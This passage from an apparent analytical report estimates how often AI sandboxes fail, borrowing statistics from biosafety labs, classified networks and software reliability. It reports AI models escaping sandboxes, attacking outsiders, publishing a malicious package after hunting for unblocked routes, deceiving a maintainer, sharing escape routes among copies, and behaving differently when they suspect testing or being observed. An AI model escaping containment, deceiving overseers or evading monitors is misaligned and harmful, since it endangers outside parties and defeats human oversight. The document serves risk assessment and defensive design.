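Philosophers call this the reference class problem. A 60-year-old cyclist who smokes belongs to the classes of 60-year-olds, cyclists and smokers. These classes have different death rates, and nothing about her determines which rate is hers.

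Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argued that the reference class problem affects more than frequentism, the view that a probability is a frequency within some class. Many philosophers had thought only frequentists faced it, but he argued that it also affects rival views, including some that treat a probability as a degree of belief. He thought the views that avoid it are too thin to make clear why probabilities should guide anyone's decisions. His solution to part of the problem is to make every probability conditional, so a sandbox has a chance of failing only given that it is a facility of some kind. Nobody then has to work out which figure is the true one, but a developer deciding whether to start a test still has to choose a condition.

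*Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case* (2023) makes a similar point about medicine. Calling a probability a degree of belief does not help, because the hard part is working out which objective considerations should constrain that belief.

A traditional rule, associated with the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, is to use the narrowest reference class that has reliable statistics. For a sandbox, the narrowest class might be the developer's own test environments since the last round of repairs, but there is almost no data on that class. The rule gives no way to decide how much similarity to give up for more data.

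Statistical methods can help someone who makes many predictions choose reference classes. An insurer can compare thousands of predicted deaths with actual deaths and adjust its classes until the predictions fit. But *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* concedes that such methods cannot solve the problem for an individual case. A developer has one test programme and, with luck, very few failures to compare with its predictions.

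A developer has good reason to prefer a reference class if its members share a feature that plausibly changes the failure rate, such as barriers that people set up by hand. It is not enough that the contents are equally frightening or that the class gives a comfortable answer. The choice is more credible if the developer makes it before looking at the rates. Fouchier had reasons for narrowing the class to laboratories like his own, but he had to guess part of the effect. If several classes are about equally defensible, the developer should repeat the calculation with each and report the spread.

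### How to update a rate

After choosing another field's failure record, a developer needs a way to combine that record with its own experience. Nuclear engineers do this routinely. Swiss rules require plants to update industry-wide component failure rates using their own records, and Kasperek's *Simple Bayesian Updating by Cross-Entropy Minimization* describes how the Leibstadt plant does so.

The simplest method expresses the prior as a gamma distribution, a curve that shows how plausible each possible failure rate is. Two numbers, α and β, define the curve, and it is easiest to think of them as a record of α failures in β years. The average of the curve is α ÷ β. A longer record with the same average gives a narrower curve. At each possible rate λ, the height of the curve is proportional to:

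λ^(α − 1) × e^(−βλ)

Now suppose the developer observes k failures in T years. Under the Poisson model, the chance of that result at rate λ is proportional to λ^k × e^(−Tλ). Bayes' rule says to multiply the prior by this chance, which gives:

λ^(α + k − 1) × e^(−(β + T)λ)

The updated distribution is another gamma curve, with α + k in place of α and β + T in place of β, so updating means adding the new failures and years to the prior's. If the prior is equivalent to 2 failures in 10 years and the developer then sees 3 failures in 5 years, the result is equivalent to 5 failures in 15 years, or 0.33 a year. That is between the prior's 0.2 and the new data's 0.6, and closer to the prior because the prior counts for twice as many years.

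### Discounting borrowed data

Adding the records this way gives a borrowed year as much weight as one of the developer's own, which is too much if the year comes from another field. Medical statisticians have a similar problem when they use patients from an old trial to help judge a new one. The practice is common enough that *Use of Bayesian Methodology in Clinical Trials of Drugs and Biologics* (2026), draft guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration, covers it.

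One standard tool in clinical trials is the power prior, which gives the old data a weight between 0 (ignored) and 1 (counted in full). *Challenges of using external data in clinical trials* explains that if the old trial had 200 patients, a weight of 0.1 is like including 20 of them. *Bayesian methods in clinical trials* points out that a weight above 1 does not generally make sense, because it would count old patients for more than new ones. With a gamma prior, discounting means multiplying both α and β by the weight.

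Suppose a developer bases its prior on the four infections in 2,044 laboratory-years. Its direct record could be 4 incidents in 4 developer-years, counting one incident and one year for each developer with a containment failure in 2026. This record is only illustrative because it leaves out any developer that had no failures.

| Weight on the laboratory data | Laboratory data count as | After adding 4 incidents in 4 years | Estimated rate per year |
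|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 4 in 2,044 years | 8 in 2,048 | 0.4% |
| 5% | 0.2 in 102.2 years | 4.2 in 106.2 | 4% |
| 0.1% | 0.004 in 2.044 years | 4.004 in 6.044 | 66% |

These rates are average numbers of failures. At 66 per cent, a developer would average 0.66 failures a year but have only a 48 per cent chance of at least one in any given year, because some years would have several.

The choice of weight changes the estimate by a factor of about 170. At Leibstadt, by contrast, engineers changed how they fitted the prior for every component, and the calculated frequency of core damage rose by only 3.7 per cent. The details of a prior matter little when there is plenty of data or when the prior and the data roughly agree, but AI sandboxes meet neither condition.

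Reznik (2026), in *The Optimal Discounting Parameter of the Power Prior under Predictive Log-Loss*, derived a formula for the weight that gives the best predictions on average:

best weight = d ÷ (2 × N × D + d)

Here N is the number of borrowed observations, d is the number of unknown quantities (one, in this case), and D measures how much the two sources differ per observation. The best weight is 1 if the sources don't differ. Otherwise, the borrowed data are worth at most d ÷ 2D observations, however large N is. The table applies the formula to the laboratory data for several possible true rates of AI failure. The formula is an approximation that works best with larger samples, so only the rough sizes of the results matter.

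| True AI failure rate per year | Best weight | Laboratory data are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 100% | 2,044 years |
| 1% | 5% | About 100 years |
| 26% | 0.1% | About 2 years |
| 100% | 0.02% | About 6 months |

The formula requires the true AI rate, which the developer is trying to find out, so it is more useful for showing what a choice of weight implies. A developer that picks 5 per cent implicitly assumes that AI sandboxes fail either about five times as often as laboratories or about one-thirtieth as often. The weight does not have to be exact. Reznik found that using twice the best weight makes predictions only slightly worse.

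### When the prior and the data disagree

If given full weight, the laboratory record implies an average of 0.008 failures in four developer-years and a chance of about 1 in 2 billion of seeing four or more. Statisticians call this a prior-data conflict, which *Weakly informative priors and prior-data conflict checking for likelihood-free inference* (2022) describes as a prior that puts all its probability on values the data make very unlikely. Kasperek gives 5 per cent as a common cut-off for a serious conflict and uses 1 in 1,000 as a very lenient one.

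At least one assumption is wrong, but the conflict doesn't show which. AI sandboxes may be much worse at containment than laboratories. The four incidents may also be closer to one independent failure, since the developers shared a supplier, but even a single failure in four years would have had only about a 1 in 130 chance.

Discounting makes the conflict between the two records harder to see but does not resolve it. The estimate of 4 per cent, from a weight of 5 per cent, fits neither record. At that rate, the expected totals would be about 80 laboratory infections, instead of the four that occurred, and 0.16 incidents across the AI developers. With a smaller weight, the data outweigh the prior sooner, but the prior's average is still 0.2 per cent. Even with a weight of 0.1 per cent, the chance of four or more failures under the prior is only about 1 in 2,300.

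A mixture prior handles the disagreement better. *On regional treatment effect assessment using robust MAP priors* (2026) explains that statisticians usually combine the borrowed prior with a much vaguer one, and set the weights by how likely they think the two sources are to be related.

Suppose that before 2026 a developer had put 90 per cent of its belief on the laboratory record and 10 per cent on a vague prior equivalent to one failure in one year. Four failures in four years are about 160 million times as likely under the vague prior, so the developer would shift almost all its belief to that prior. Its estimate would become 5 failures in 5 years, or one a year. If the four years had passed without a failure, the developer would have ended with 98 per cent of its belief on the laboratory record and an estimate of about 0.6 per cent a year.

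*Optimal Biological Dose Combination Finding* (2026), a paper on drug trials, recommends a mixture because it limits the error that mismatched data can cause, whereas the error from a fixed discount can grow without limit as the mismatch gets worse. The mixture needs a sensible vague part, because that part takes over when the borrowed record is irrelevant.

Writing down the mixture before seeing the failures is simpler than adding the vague part afterwards, which might seem like cheating. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) acknowledges this worry but regards changing a prior as no different in principle from changing any other part of a model that has failed a check.

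### Laboratory-years and developer-years

Laboratory-years and developer-years are not equivalent, but all of these calculations add them together as if they were. If one developer-year contained as many chances of failure as 511 laboratory-years, the two records would agree exactly.

Rates can also be converted per worker. At the NIAID rate of about one infection per 100 full-time workers a year, a developer with 100 people working on dangerous tests would expect about one failure a year, which matches the illustrative AI rate. The match is probably a coincidence, because nobody has shown that sandbox failures rise with the number of staff, but equating a developer with a laboratory is no better justified.

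The events also differ, since the four infections were breaches that spread to nobody else and the AI incidents were escapes. Counting only escapes in both records would widen the gap between them.

A fairer comparison would count how often people set up or rely on a barrier. Neither field seems to publish that figure. Until one does, the laboratory rate is a good reason not to set the prior near zero, though it is poor evidence for any particular number.

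### When the calculation itself is wrong

A developer might prefer to forget about other fields and calculate the failure rate from the sandbox's design. If the answer is tiny, most of the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the calculation is wrong. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, pointed out that a report which puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion really gives the chance of disaster if its argument is sound. The full chance has two parts:

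(chance if the argument is sound × chance that it is sound) + (chance if it is flawed × chance that it is flawed)

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the report contains a serious flaw, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster if it does. The total chance of disaster is then just over one in a million, a thousand times the figure in the report.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 may be optimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1 and 1 per cent of biomedical papers if every paper received as much scrutiny as those in top journals, and many flawed papers are never retracted. Even experts can overlook something important when the stakes are high. In the Castle Bravo nuclear test of 1954, the bomb's designers missed a reaction involving one of its ingredients, and the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted.

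Long arguments are especially vulnerable to mistakes. One safety analysis for a particle collider at Brookhaven, in New York, used about 30 steps to put the risk of one possible catastrophe below 2 in a billion a year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the chance of at least one mistake would be about 0.3 per cent. The collider had been running for five years when two researchers noticed a gap in the argument. Their corrected estimate was even lower, but nobody could have known that beforehand.

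The same reasoning applies to a sandbox. Suppose a developer calculates that its sandbox has a one in a million chance of failing each year, but thinks there is a 1 in 100 chance that the calculation depends on a false assumption, such as that the machines are offline. If the assumption is false, the developer thinks the chance of failure is 50 per cent a year. The total chance of failure is then about 0.5 per cent a year, 5,000 times the calculated figure. Reducing the calculated risk tenfold would hardly change the total.

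Rates from other fields can help estimate the hardest part of this sum, the chance of failure if the argument is flawed. Fouchier estimated less than one infection in a million years. If there is a 1 in 10 chance that his reasoning is flawed, and the ordinary rate of 0.2 per cent a year applies in that case, the total is about one infection every 5,000 years.

Ord and colleagues point out that if a calculation that puts a risk close to zero is flawed, the true risk could be much higher but hardly any lower. They agree that for middling estimates, a flaw could just as easily mean that the true risk is lower. There are ways to try to reduce the chance of a flaw. A second argument helps a great deal if it is independent of the first but, as with barriers, it adds very little if both depend on the same assumption. Ord and colleagues also suggest having one team estimate the risk and another argue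 that the danger is real.

The gamma-Poisson estimate needs the same correction. With the laboratory data at full weight, its 95 per cent range is narrow, from about 0.17 to 0.70 per cent a year, but that range is right only if laboratories and AI developers fail at the same underlying rate. If there is a 10 per cent chance that they don't, and AI developers have about one failure a year in that case, the estimate rises from 0.4 per cent to about 10 per cent.

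## Where the comparison holds and where it fails

Failure rates from laboratories and secret networks are useful for estimating those of AI sandboxes only if sandboxes fail for some of the same reasons. Almost every accident involves someone's mistake, so similarities are easy to find. A similarity matters here only if it affects how often a barrier fails or how long the failure lasts.

### Causes the fields share

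Nine of the ten incidents that developers disclosed in 2026 began with an internet connection that somebody had left open, apparently by mistake. Human error caused most of the American laboratory incidents that Klotz reviewed, and CISA's testers most often got in through valid accounts, some of which still had default passwords. Even people who study containment make such mistakes. *Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) describes the development of SandboxEscapeBench, the sandbox escape test that AISI introduced in March. During development, models found four ways out that the researchers had not intended, two of which relied on default login details.

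A false belief that the hazard is sealed or dead does more lasting damage, because people who hold it see no reason to check. Dugway shipped live anthrax for 12 years because its staff thought they had killed it. Anthropic did not look for escapes from tests that it thought were offline. The company also went eleven months without noticing a gap in one of its safety classifiers, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). A classifier is a different kind of defence from a sandbox, but this gap also lasted because the company saw no reason to check.

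With AI, a false belief about containment can also change how the contained system behaves. A wrong label on a tube does not change the bacteria, but Anthropic passed its mistake on to Claude by telling the model it had no internet access. One research model spent a long time checking whether the internet it could reach was real, and concluded that it was on a replica of the entire internet. Anthropic thinks the model interpreted the evidence in a biased way, so the false statement was not the only cause, but it did give the model a reason to continue.

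Organisations also notice warnings but fail to act firmly on them, as Teixeira's supervisors did and OpenAI's responders did after the June alert. An alert from a hacking test is especially easy to dismiss because the models are supposed to be attacking something.

Outsiders often discover the breach first, as they did with several of the big intelligence leaks and the attack on Hugging Face. If people in a field rely on outsiders to find failures, their counts will mostly include failures that a victim noticed.

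These causes are so ordinary that they probably contribute to failures in hospitals and airlines too. They are a reason to expect sandboxes to fail at a noticeable rate, but only weak evidence that the rate will match a laboratory's. Some causes that are common elsewhere have also been absent from the AI incidents so far. None of the ten is known to have involved an employee who deliberately released a model, as Snowden and Manning released documents. Equipment problems featured in about a third of the Canadian laboratory incidents in 2024, but a sandbox has no filters or waste pipes to wear out.

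### When several layers share a fault

Developers usually rely on more than one barrier, so they need to know how often barriers fail together. Nuclear engineers estimate this with the beta-factor model, which divides each layer's failures into two kinds. A share β (beta) comes from faults that disable every layer at once, and the rest affect one layer at a time. If each layer fails with probability q, the chance that two layers fail together is approximately:

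((1 − β) × q)² + β × q

The squared term covers separate failures that happen to coincide, and β × q covers the shared faults.

Suppose each of two layers fails 1 per cent of the time. If their failures are independent, both fail together 0.01 per cent of the time. If a tenth of each layer's failures come from faults they share, those faults make both fail 0.1 per cent of the time, and separate failures coincide another 0.0081 per cent of the time, for a total of about 0.11 per cent. The pair then fails about 11 times as often, although each layer still fails 1 per cent of the time.

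| Share of failures that are common (β) | Both of two layers fail | All of three layers fail |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.01% | 0.0001% |
| 1% | 0.02% | 0.01% |
| 10% | 0.11% | 0.10% |
| 50% | 0.50% | 0.50% |

Adding a third layer divides the risk by 100 if failures are independent, but achieves almost nothing if a tenth of them are shared. With two layers, making separate failures ten times rarer in both without reducing shared faults would only lower the joint failure rate from 0.11 to 0.10 per cent. Halving the shared faults instead would lower it to about 0.06 per cent.

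The model is crude, since a real fault might disable two layers out of three. It also needs a value for β, which reactor operators can estimate from decades of records on pumps and valves, but nobody has published a comparable record for sandboxes.

Anthropic's tests of its monitors show how two layers of defence can share a fault. In the Mythos 5 incident, the same biased reasoning defeated both the model's own restraint and a monitor that read the model's reasoning afterwards. Defences that work differently did better when Anthropic tested them on the three incidents it had studied in depth. The classifiers it ships with a released model would have blocked all three, and auto mode, which checks an agent's actions before they run, would have blocked two.

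The beta-factor model also applies to developers that buy test environments from one firm. Suppose four developers each have a 10 per cent chance of an open connection each year. If their failures are independent, all four fail in 1 year in 10,000, and 66 per cent of years have no failures. If half of each developer's failures come from a fault at their shared supplier, all four fail in 5 per cent of years, 500 times as often, but the share of years with no failures rises to 77 per cent.

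A shared supplier produces more quiet years as well as more disastrous ones. Before 2026, a developer had little reason to take comfort from its three competitors' apparently clean records, because all four companies were using Irregular's tests.

Sharing a supplier had one advantage. Once Anthropic had found its incidents and raised the problem with Irregular, Irregular could warn the others, whereas four unrelated faults would have had to be discovered separately.

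### A hazard that searches

A pathogen does not look for a way out. Suppose a building has 20 exits. Each day, 19 of them each have a one in a million chance of being open, and the last has a 1 in 100 chance. Something that drifts to one exit at random each day gets out about one day in 2,000, while something that tries every exit gets out about one day in 100, because the weakest exit determines its chances.

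Mythos 5 behaved like the second kind of hazard when it published its malicious package. Unlike a virus stopped by a sealed door, it looked for another route. It needed an email address, which required a phone number, which cost money. It tried to use credentials for online payment services and looked for cryptocurrency. When that failed, it found a free email provider that the package site had not blocked.

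Models can also search quickly. The Coalition for Secure AI, an industry group, counts 17,600 attacker actions over four and a half days in the Hugging Face incident, or about one every 22 seconds. The attack involved hundreds of agents, so individual agents may have been slower, but few teams of hired testers could keep up that pace.

However, models don't always search for a way out, and the danger seems to come mainly from models that are stuck. Suppose a model searches in 2 per cent of runs and escapes in 1 per cent of those, while each of the other runs has a one in a million chance of an accidental escape. The model would then escape in about 2 of every 10,000 runs, and more than 99 per cent of those escapes would come from runs in which it searched. A laboratory's accident rate would be a fair guide to the other 98 per cent of runs, but those runs contribute almost none of the risk.

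### Runs, copies and expiring rates

Staff at the US Army's infectious disease institute had a potential exposure about once per 2,700 entries to BSL-3 laboratories in 2010, while Anthropic's first search found harm in about one in 23,500 hacking runs. The AI failures were rarer per run than the exposures were per entry, but a break-in at an outside company is much more serious than a potential exposure. The bigger difference is that a developer can do many more runs by buying more computing power, whereas the Army could not have sent people into its laboratories a thousand times as often the next year.

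Fouchier's one-in-a-million risk is small for a single laboratory-year, but the same chance of an escape in each of the 481 million transcripts that Anthropic later searched would have meant about 481 escapes. Most of those transcripts, however, came from work far less dangerous than hacking tests.

Copies of a model can also share what they find. Suppose a developer runs 1,000 copies, each with a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out. If they can't communicate, an average of 0.1 copies will escape. If any copy that finds a way out can tell the rest, and they all follow, the chance of any escape is still 9.5 per cent, but the average number of escapes rises to about 95. OpenAI's agents used an unauthorised message board in this way, and AISI's agents reused accounts that others had left for them. Sharing is not inevitable, since the agents in each of the Anthropic incidents worked alone,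 and a developer can reduce it by cutting the connections between runs.

The least familiar problem for a biologist would be that models are getting better at escaping, whereas the bacteria that escaped at Sverdlovsk in 1979 have not become better at getting through filters since. Marchand and colleagues found that a model released within two months of their benchmark's publication had already saturated it.

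A failure rate for AI should therefore be reported with the date it applies to. Suppose, for illustration, that a sandbox stays the same while models' chance of escaping it doubles every four months. The average rate over the past year would then be less than half of today's rate and an eighth of the average over the coming year. AISI ran into this problem when it continued to allow open internet access based on a judgement it had made about earlier models.

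Extrapolating from a trend may not solve the problem either. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists among its limitations that models' capabilities and inclinations might both change suddenly with scale.

### Advantages a laboratory lacks

Investigators often can't establish how a laboratory infection happened, as with eight of the 11 reported to NIH, but an AI developer has a full transcript and can replay a run from any step with one detail changed. When Anthropic replayed the Opus 4.7 attack with added clues that nobody had authorised it, the model went ahead much less often. Similar changes had little effect on Mythos 5 until the evidence was unambiguous. Clearer rules about authorisation might therefore have prevented the Opus 4.7 incident, but probably not the Mythos 5 one.

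A transcript is an imperfect record of why a model did something. When researchers questioned Mythos 5 about its attack, it was more likely to admit possible harm if they told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

Developers can also test a sandbox directly by trying to reach the internet from it while it is empty, before every run, whereas no laboratory would release anthrax to see whether it escapes. Collab365's *Anthropic makes agent evaluations stop on sandbox escape* reports that Anthropic now does such checks. If a check catches 95 per cent of open connections, it cuts the number of runs that start with one by a factor of 20, provided the check and the sandbox do not share a fault. If the same misunderstanding leads developers to leave a connection open and to omit it from the check, the sandbox will pass with that connection still open.

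Another advantage is that nobody works inside an AI sandbox. All four infections behind the rate of 0.2 per cent per laboratory-year were in people who had to be near the pathogen to do their jobs. A sandbox has no equivalent event, so this rate, the best documented in biology, strictly speaking doesn't apply to it. The closer parallels are the escapes through waste at Pirbright and parcels at Dugway, for which nobody has a good rate.

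This advantage is smaller than it looks, because people still configure the sandbox, read its output and decide whether to stop a run. A model can try to deceive them, as Mythos 5 tried to deceive the maintainer who refused its code. Marchand and colleagues left persuasion of the operators out of the scope of SandboxEscapeBench.

### What training has changed

Developers can try to train a model to respect a boundary, which a laboratory can't do with a virus. Anthropic's figures from November 2026 suggest that such training can make a large difference. Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* that, in more than 1,800 scenarios, Mythos 5 used material from outside its sandbox 39 per cent of the time, compared with 3.1 per cent for Mythos 5.2. The rate was 3.3 per cent for Opus 5.5, another recent model.

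A second Anthropic test shows the same improvement. Anthropic gave models routine tasks in sandboxes it had deliberately weakened, with something that would help, such as a file or a login, just outside (O’Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026, *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren*). A hardened outer sandbox surrounded each weak one (杨, 2026, *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统*). Mythos 5 misused what it found in 25.8 per cent of scenarios, compared with 0.6 to 1.6 per cent for the latest models (Loupia, 2026, *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*). Mythos 5.1, released after Mythos 5 but before the latest models, did so in 12.7 per cent.

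A model that crosses a closed boundary has breached it even if it touches nothing on the other side, so the misuse figures make containment look better than it is. The latest models still reached outside, or tried to, in 21 to 32 per cent of scenarios. The test's roughly 1,700 scenarios also combine only 26 weakened environments, so they are less informative than 1,700 independent trials.

Anthropic does not fully know why its models improved. 杨 reports that training on boundaries may have helped but that other factors remain unclear. In separate work, Anthropic found that more alignment training reduced the biased reasoning seen in the Mythos 5 incident. That is better evidence that training works, because the researchers changed the training and measured the result.

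Instructions can also help. When the researchers named the type of sandbox and gave six rules about its boundary, every model became 68 to 96 per cent less likely to reach outside. Removing deadlines and warnings about the consequences of failure changed the rate by at most 6 percentage points, so pressure to finish seems to have mattered less than clear rules.

The main doubt about all these figures is that a model may behave differently when it suspects a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a LessWrong forum post, examined what Anthropic had published about this. Reviewers with tools for reading a model's internal states scored each transcript from Anthropic's automated audits on a scale of 1 to 10. A score of 6 or more meant that the model seemed to treat the situation as a test and that this affected a specific choice. Mythos 5.2 scored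 that high in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 32 to 36 per cent for three other recent models. As cheema points out, Anthropic gave little indication of whether the suspicion made behaviour better or worse, or by how much.

The answer could matter a great deal. Suppose Mythos 5.2 also recognised 43 per cent of the 1,800 sandbox scenarios as tests, and committed no violations in those only because it recognised them. All of its violations would then come from the other 57 per cent, where its rate would be 5.4 per cent, still about a seventh of Mythos 5's rate. If it recognised 95 per cent of the scenarios, its rate in the rest would be 62 per cent, higher than Mythos 5's overall rate.

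Suspicion could also have the opposite effect. In Anthropic's replication of the Mythos 5 incident, the models did serious harm only after stating that their surroundings were simulated, so they might behave better where they believe the consequences are real. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive model they tested, but disagreed about whether newer models improved because of better training or because they were aware of being tested.

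The fall from 39 to 3.1 per cent is large, and at least part of it is probably real. But these rates measure how models respond to temptation in a weak sandbox, so a developer can't use them as failure rates for a strong one. Risk may also not have fallen by the same factor, because Mythos 5.2 may succeed more often when it does try to break out. Anthropic describes the model as its most capable for cybersecurity engineering (Pogorelec, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior*).

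### What happens after an escape

Once a contagious pathogen has infected someone outside the laboratory, it can keep spreading without any further link to the laboratory. A model that reaches an outside system usually still runs on its developer's computers and sends its commands from there. When AISI ended its runs and isolated the machines, the agents could do nothing more.

This changes how much harm a slow response allows. An unchecked infection that doubles every five days grows from one case to about 260,000 in 90 days. A model that does the same amount of damage each day does 90 times its first day's damage in that time. Anthropic took seven months to discover the January break-in, leaving the victim unwarned throughout, but the model had stopped within about 34 hours.

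Some effects last after the run ends. Stolen data, like a published secret, can't be recalled, and a model that doesn't spread by itself could still release harmful code that does.

The comparison with a pandemic would become much closer if a model could copy itself to computers outside its developer's control and keep running there. METR, whose research on this threat Marchand and colleagues cite, treats breaking into computing infrastructure as a prerequisite. Models have now done that, but it is only one step towards running independently, and the models in the ten incidents do not seem to have gone further.

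The potential damage is also growing simply because models are given more access. Anthropic says in an engineering post that it now routinely gives Claude enough access to take down one of the company's internal services, which it would have refused to do a year earlier. It believes failures have become less likely but could do more damage. If the chance of a failure falls by a factor of 13, as the rate of boundary violations did between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.2, but each failure does 20 times as much damage, the expected harm still rises by about half.

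### Which field to use for which part

No single field is close enough to supply one failure rate for AI sandboxes, but each can help with part of the estimate.

| Part of the problem | Best match | Main mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| Whether people leave a barrier open | High-containment laboratories | Their best rate counts infected workers |
| Whether a stuck model gets through a closed barrier | Hired attackers | A developer can run thousands of copies at once |
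| Whether a model misuses access it already has | Insiders on classified networks | Copies of one model share the same tendencies |
| How long a breach goes unnoticed | Classified networks | Developers can search full transcripts |
| How much harm follows an escape | Classified networks for stolen data, pathogens for anything that spreads by itself | Stopping the run usually stops the model |

The similarity to insiders may be the most underrated part of the comparison. In nine of the ten incidents, the models did not have to break out of containment, much as Manning and Snowden did not have to cross an air gap. But the leak rate of about one per 17 million person-years should not be applied to AI. People with clearances are different individuals, so one person's leak is little evidence that a colleague will leak too. If one copy of a model is willing to misuse an open connection, the other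 copies probably are too, so vetting a model is more like vetting an entire workforce at once.

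## What the rates imply for running dangerous tests

Suppose a developer plans 100,000 hacking runs over the next year and wants to keep the chance of any escape below 1 per cent. If the runs are independent, the chance of an escape in each run must be below about 1 in 10 million. In Anthropic's first search, Claude attacked outsiders in about 4 of every 100,000 runs, roughly 400 times that rate.

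A better sandbox might meet the target, but the developer would struggle to prove it. By the rule of three, the developer would need about 30 million runs without a failure, more than 200 times as many as Anthropic searched. At ten hours a run, that is about 34,000 years of running time. Even with 10,000 copies working at once, it would take three and a half years, and the developer would have replaced the model long before the runs finished.

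### Why testing cannot prove it

Aircraft engineers faced this problem decades ago, because the most critical equipment on an airliner has to fail less than once in a billion hours. NASA researchers Butler and Finelli (1993) calculated in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* how long it would take to test a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for more than a million years, on average, before it failed. Testing 10,000 copies at the same time would still take 114 years.

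Engineers can also repair each fault they find and use the trend in the failure rate to predict how reliable the program will become. Butler and Finelli tried this with data from an earlier experiment, in which one program's chance of failing on a given input fell from 98 per cent after the first repair to 0.08 per cent after the sixth. If the trend continued, testers would have to remove 23 faults to reach the aviation standard, and the last would take about 340,000 years to appear.

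Later faults take so long to find because the frequent ones show up first. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) cites some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running. A repair can also introduce a new fault, so testers need another long period without failures after each repair. Before restarting its hacking tests on 7 July, OpenAI repaired the flaw it knew about, but agents got out through a different one within about a day.

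Littlewood and Strigini give a simple formula for what a clean record is worth to someone with no other information. If the system has completed t₀ runs without a failure:

chance that the next t runs are clean = t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

A developer with 100,000 clean runs therefore has a 50 per cent chance of completing another 100,000 without a failure. To raise that chance to 99 per cent, it would need 9.9 million clean runs. That is still infeasible, though it is only about a third of the number the rule of three requires, because the formula used here gives a best estimate rather than a cautious bound.

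Littlewood and Strigini show that a developer who tests a system for 1,000 hours can conclude that it will probably run for a million hours without failing only if they were essentially that confident in the design before the test. A good track record doesn't justify that much confidence. If ten sandboxes from the same team had all met the standard, Littlewood and Strigini's formula would give the eleventh only an 11 in 12 chance of meeting it.

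Butler and Finelli found one exception, a system that works slowly but that engineers can test quickly. If it received one input a month and each test took a tenth of a second, 16 days of testing would be enough even for the one in a billion target. Part of a sandbox can also be tested quickly. A model's run takes hours, but a program could set up an empty sandbox and try to reach the internet from it in perhaps a minute. If it did so 30,000 times and never got through, the chance of an open connection would be below about 1 in 10,000. This covers only the faults that the program looks for. Littlewood and Strigini returned to the subject in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (2011) and observed that cheap computing had made very long tests feasible, so more of the remaining doubt was about whether the test equipment could be trusted.

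A developer can also make the target provable by dividing it between two layers. If the sandbox fails once in 100,000 runs and a live monitor misses 1 breach in 100, harm follows once in 10 million runs. Three hundred thousand clean runs would support the first figure, and 300 staged breaches, all caught, would support the second. That is about a hundredth of the testing the undivided target would need. However, multiplying the two figures assumes that the layers fail independently. Butler and Finelli argue that experiments can't establish this at such low failure rates, because failures of both layers at once are too rare to observe. The developer has to justify the assumption from the design instead.

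### Fewer failures, faster detection or less damage

A developer that can't prove its sandbox is safe can still reduce the expected loss, which is the average number of incidents multiplied by the average damage from each. It can spend money on preventing incidents, noticing them sooner or limiting the damage. The best choice depends mainly on how quickly the damage builds up.

Suppose the developer does 100,000 runs a year and leaves the internet open in 1 in 1,000 of them, and its model attacks an outsider in 5 per cent of the open runs. The developer will average five incidents a year. Suppose also that each incident goes unnoticed for 90 days and costs $1 million in total. If the damage builds up slowly, $100,000 of that is immediate and each day before discovery adds $10,000. If the damage is mostly immediate, it starts at $910,000 and each day adds $1,000.

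| What the developer does | Yearly loss if damage builds up slowly | Yearly loss if damage is mostly immediate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $5 million | $5 million |
| Checks that catch 80% of open connections | $1 million | $1 million |
| Detection after 1 day instead of 90 | $0.55 million | $4.56 million |
| Limits that halve the damage | $2.5 million | $2.5 million |
| Both checks and faster detection | $0.11 million | $0.91 million |

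If each measure costs $1 million a year and damage builds up slowly, the developer should buy only faster detection, since adding the checks would save just another $440,000. If damage is mostly immediate, it should buy the checks, and next-day detection is hardly worth paying for. The 2026 incidents caused both kinds of damage. Mythos 5's malicious package reached fifteen systems within an hour, whereas the attack on Hugging Face lasted about three days, so a quick response could have prevented much of it.

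These invented figures leave out disasters. If one incident in 10,000 caused $100 billion of damage, that would add $10 million to the expected cost of each incident, ten times the ordinary damage. Prevention would then be worth far more, and detection would help only if it came before the disaster was complete. Outsiders also bear most of the damage, so a developer that counts only its own losses will spend too little on these measures.

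### Short tests and long-running work

A dangerous-capability evaluation is usually short, and the developer can often isolate it from everything else and discard the sandbox afterwards. But the safeguards are off, and the model's task is to attack something.

Developers also use untrusted models for long-running internal work, such as writing the company's code. These models can keep their safeguards, and they are easier to monitor because any attack would be out of place. But the work requires access to the company's systems, so developers can't seal the models off.

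A target of almost no failures makes even less sense for this work than for tests. Ten thousand agents working around the clock for a year accumulate about 88 million agent-hours. To keep the chance of a serious breach below 1 per cent, they would have to fail less than once in about 9 billion hours, which is nine times as strict as the standard for airliners. It is more realistic to assume that some agents will misbehave, give each one only the access it needs, and have something else review its changes before they take effect. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes such controls. The company's most autonomous internal agents work in sandboxes or under automatic checks on their actions, and an automated reviewer examines changes to infrastructure code.

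Before the incidents, Anthropic and OpenAI both monitored internal coding more closely than tests, probably because staff thought the tests were already sealed. Anthropic admits that its monitoring missed evaluations, especially those run by outside partners. OpenAI had also focused less on research.

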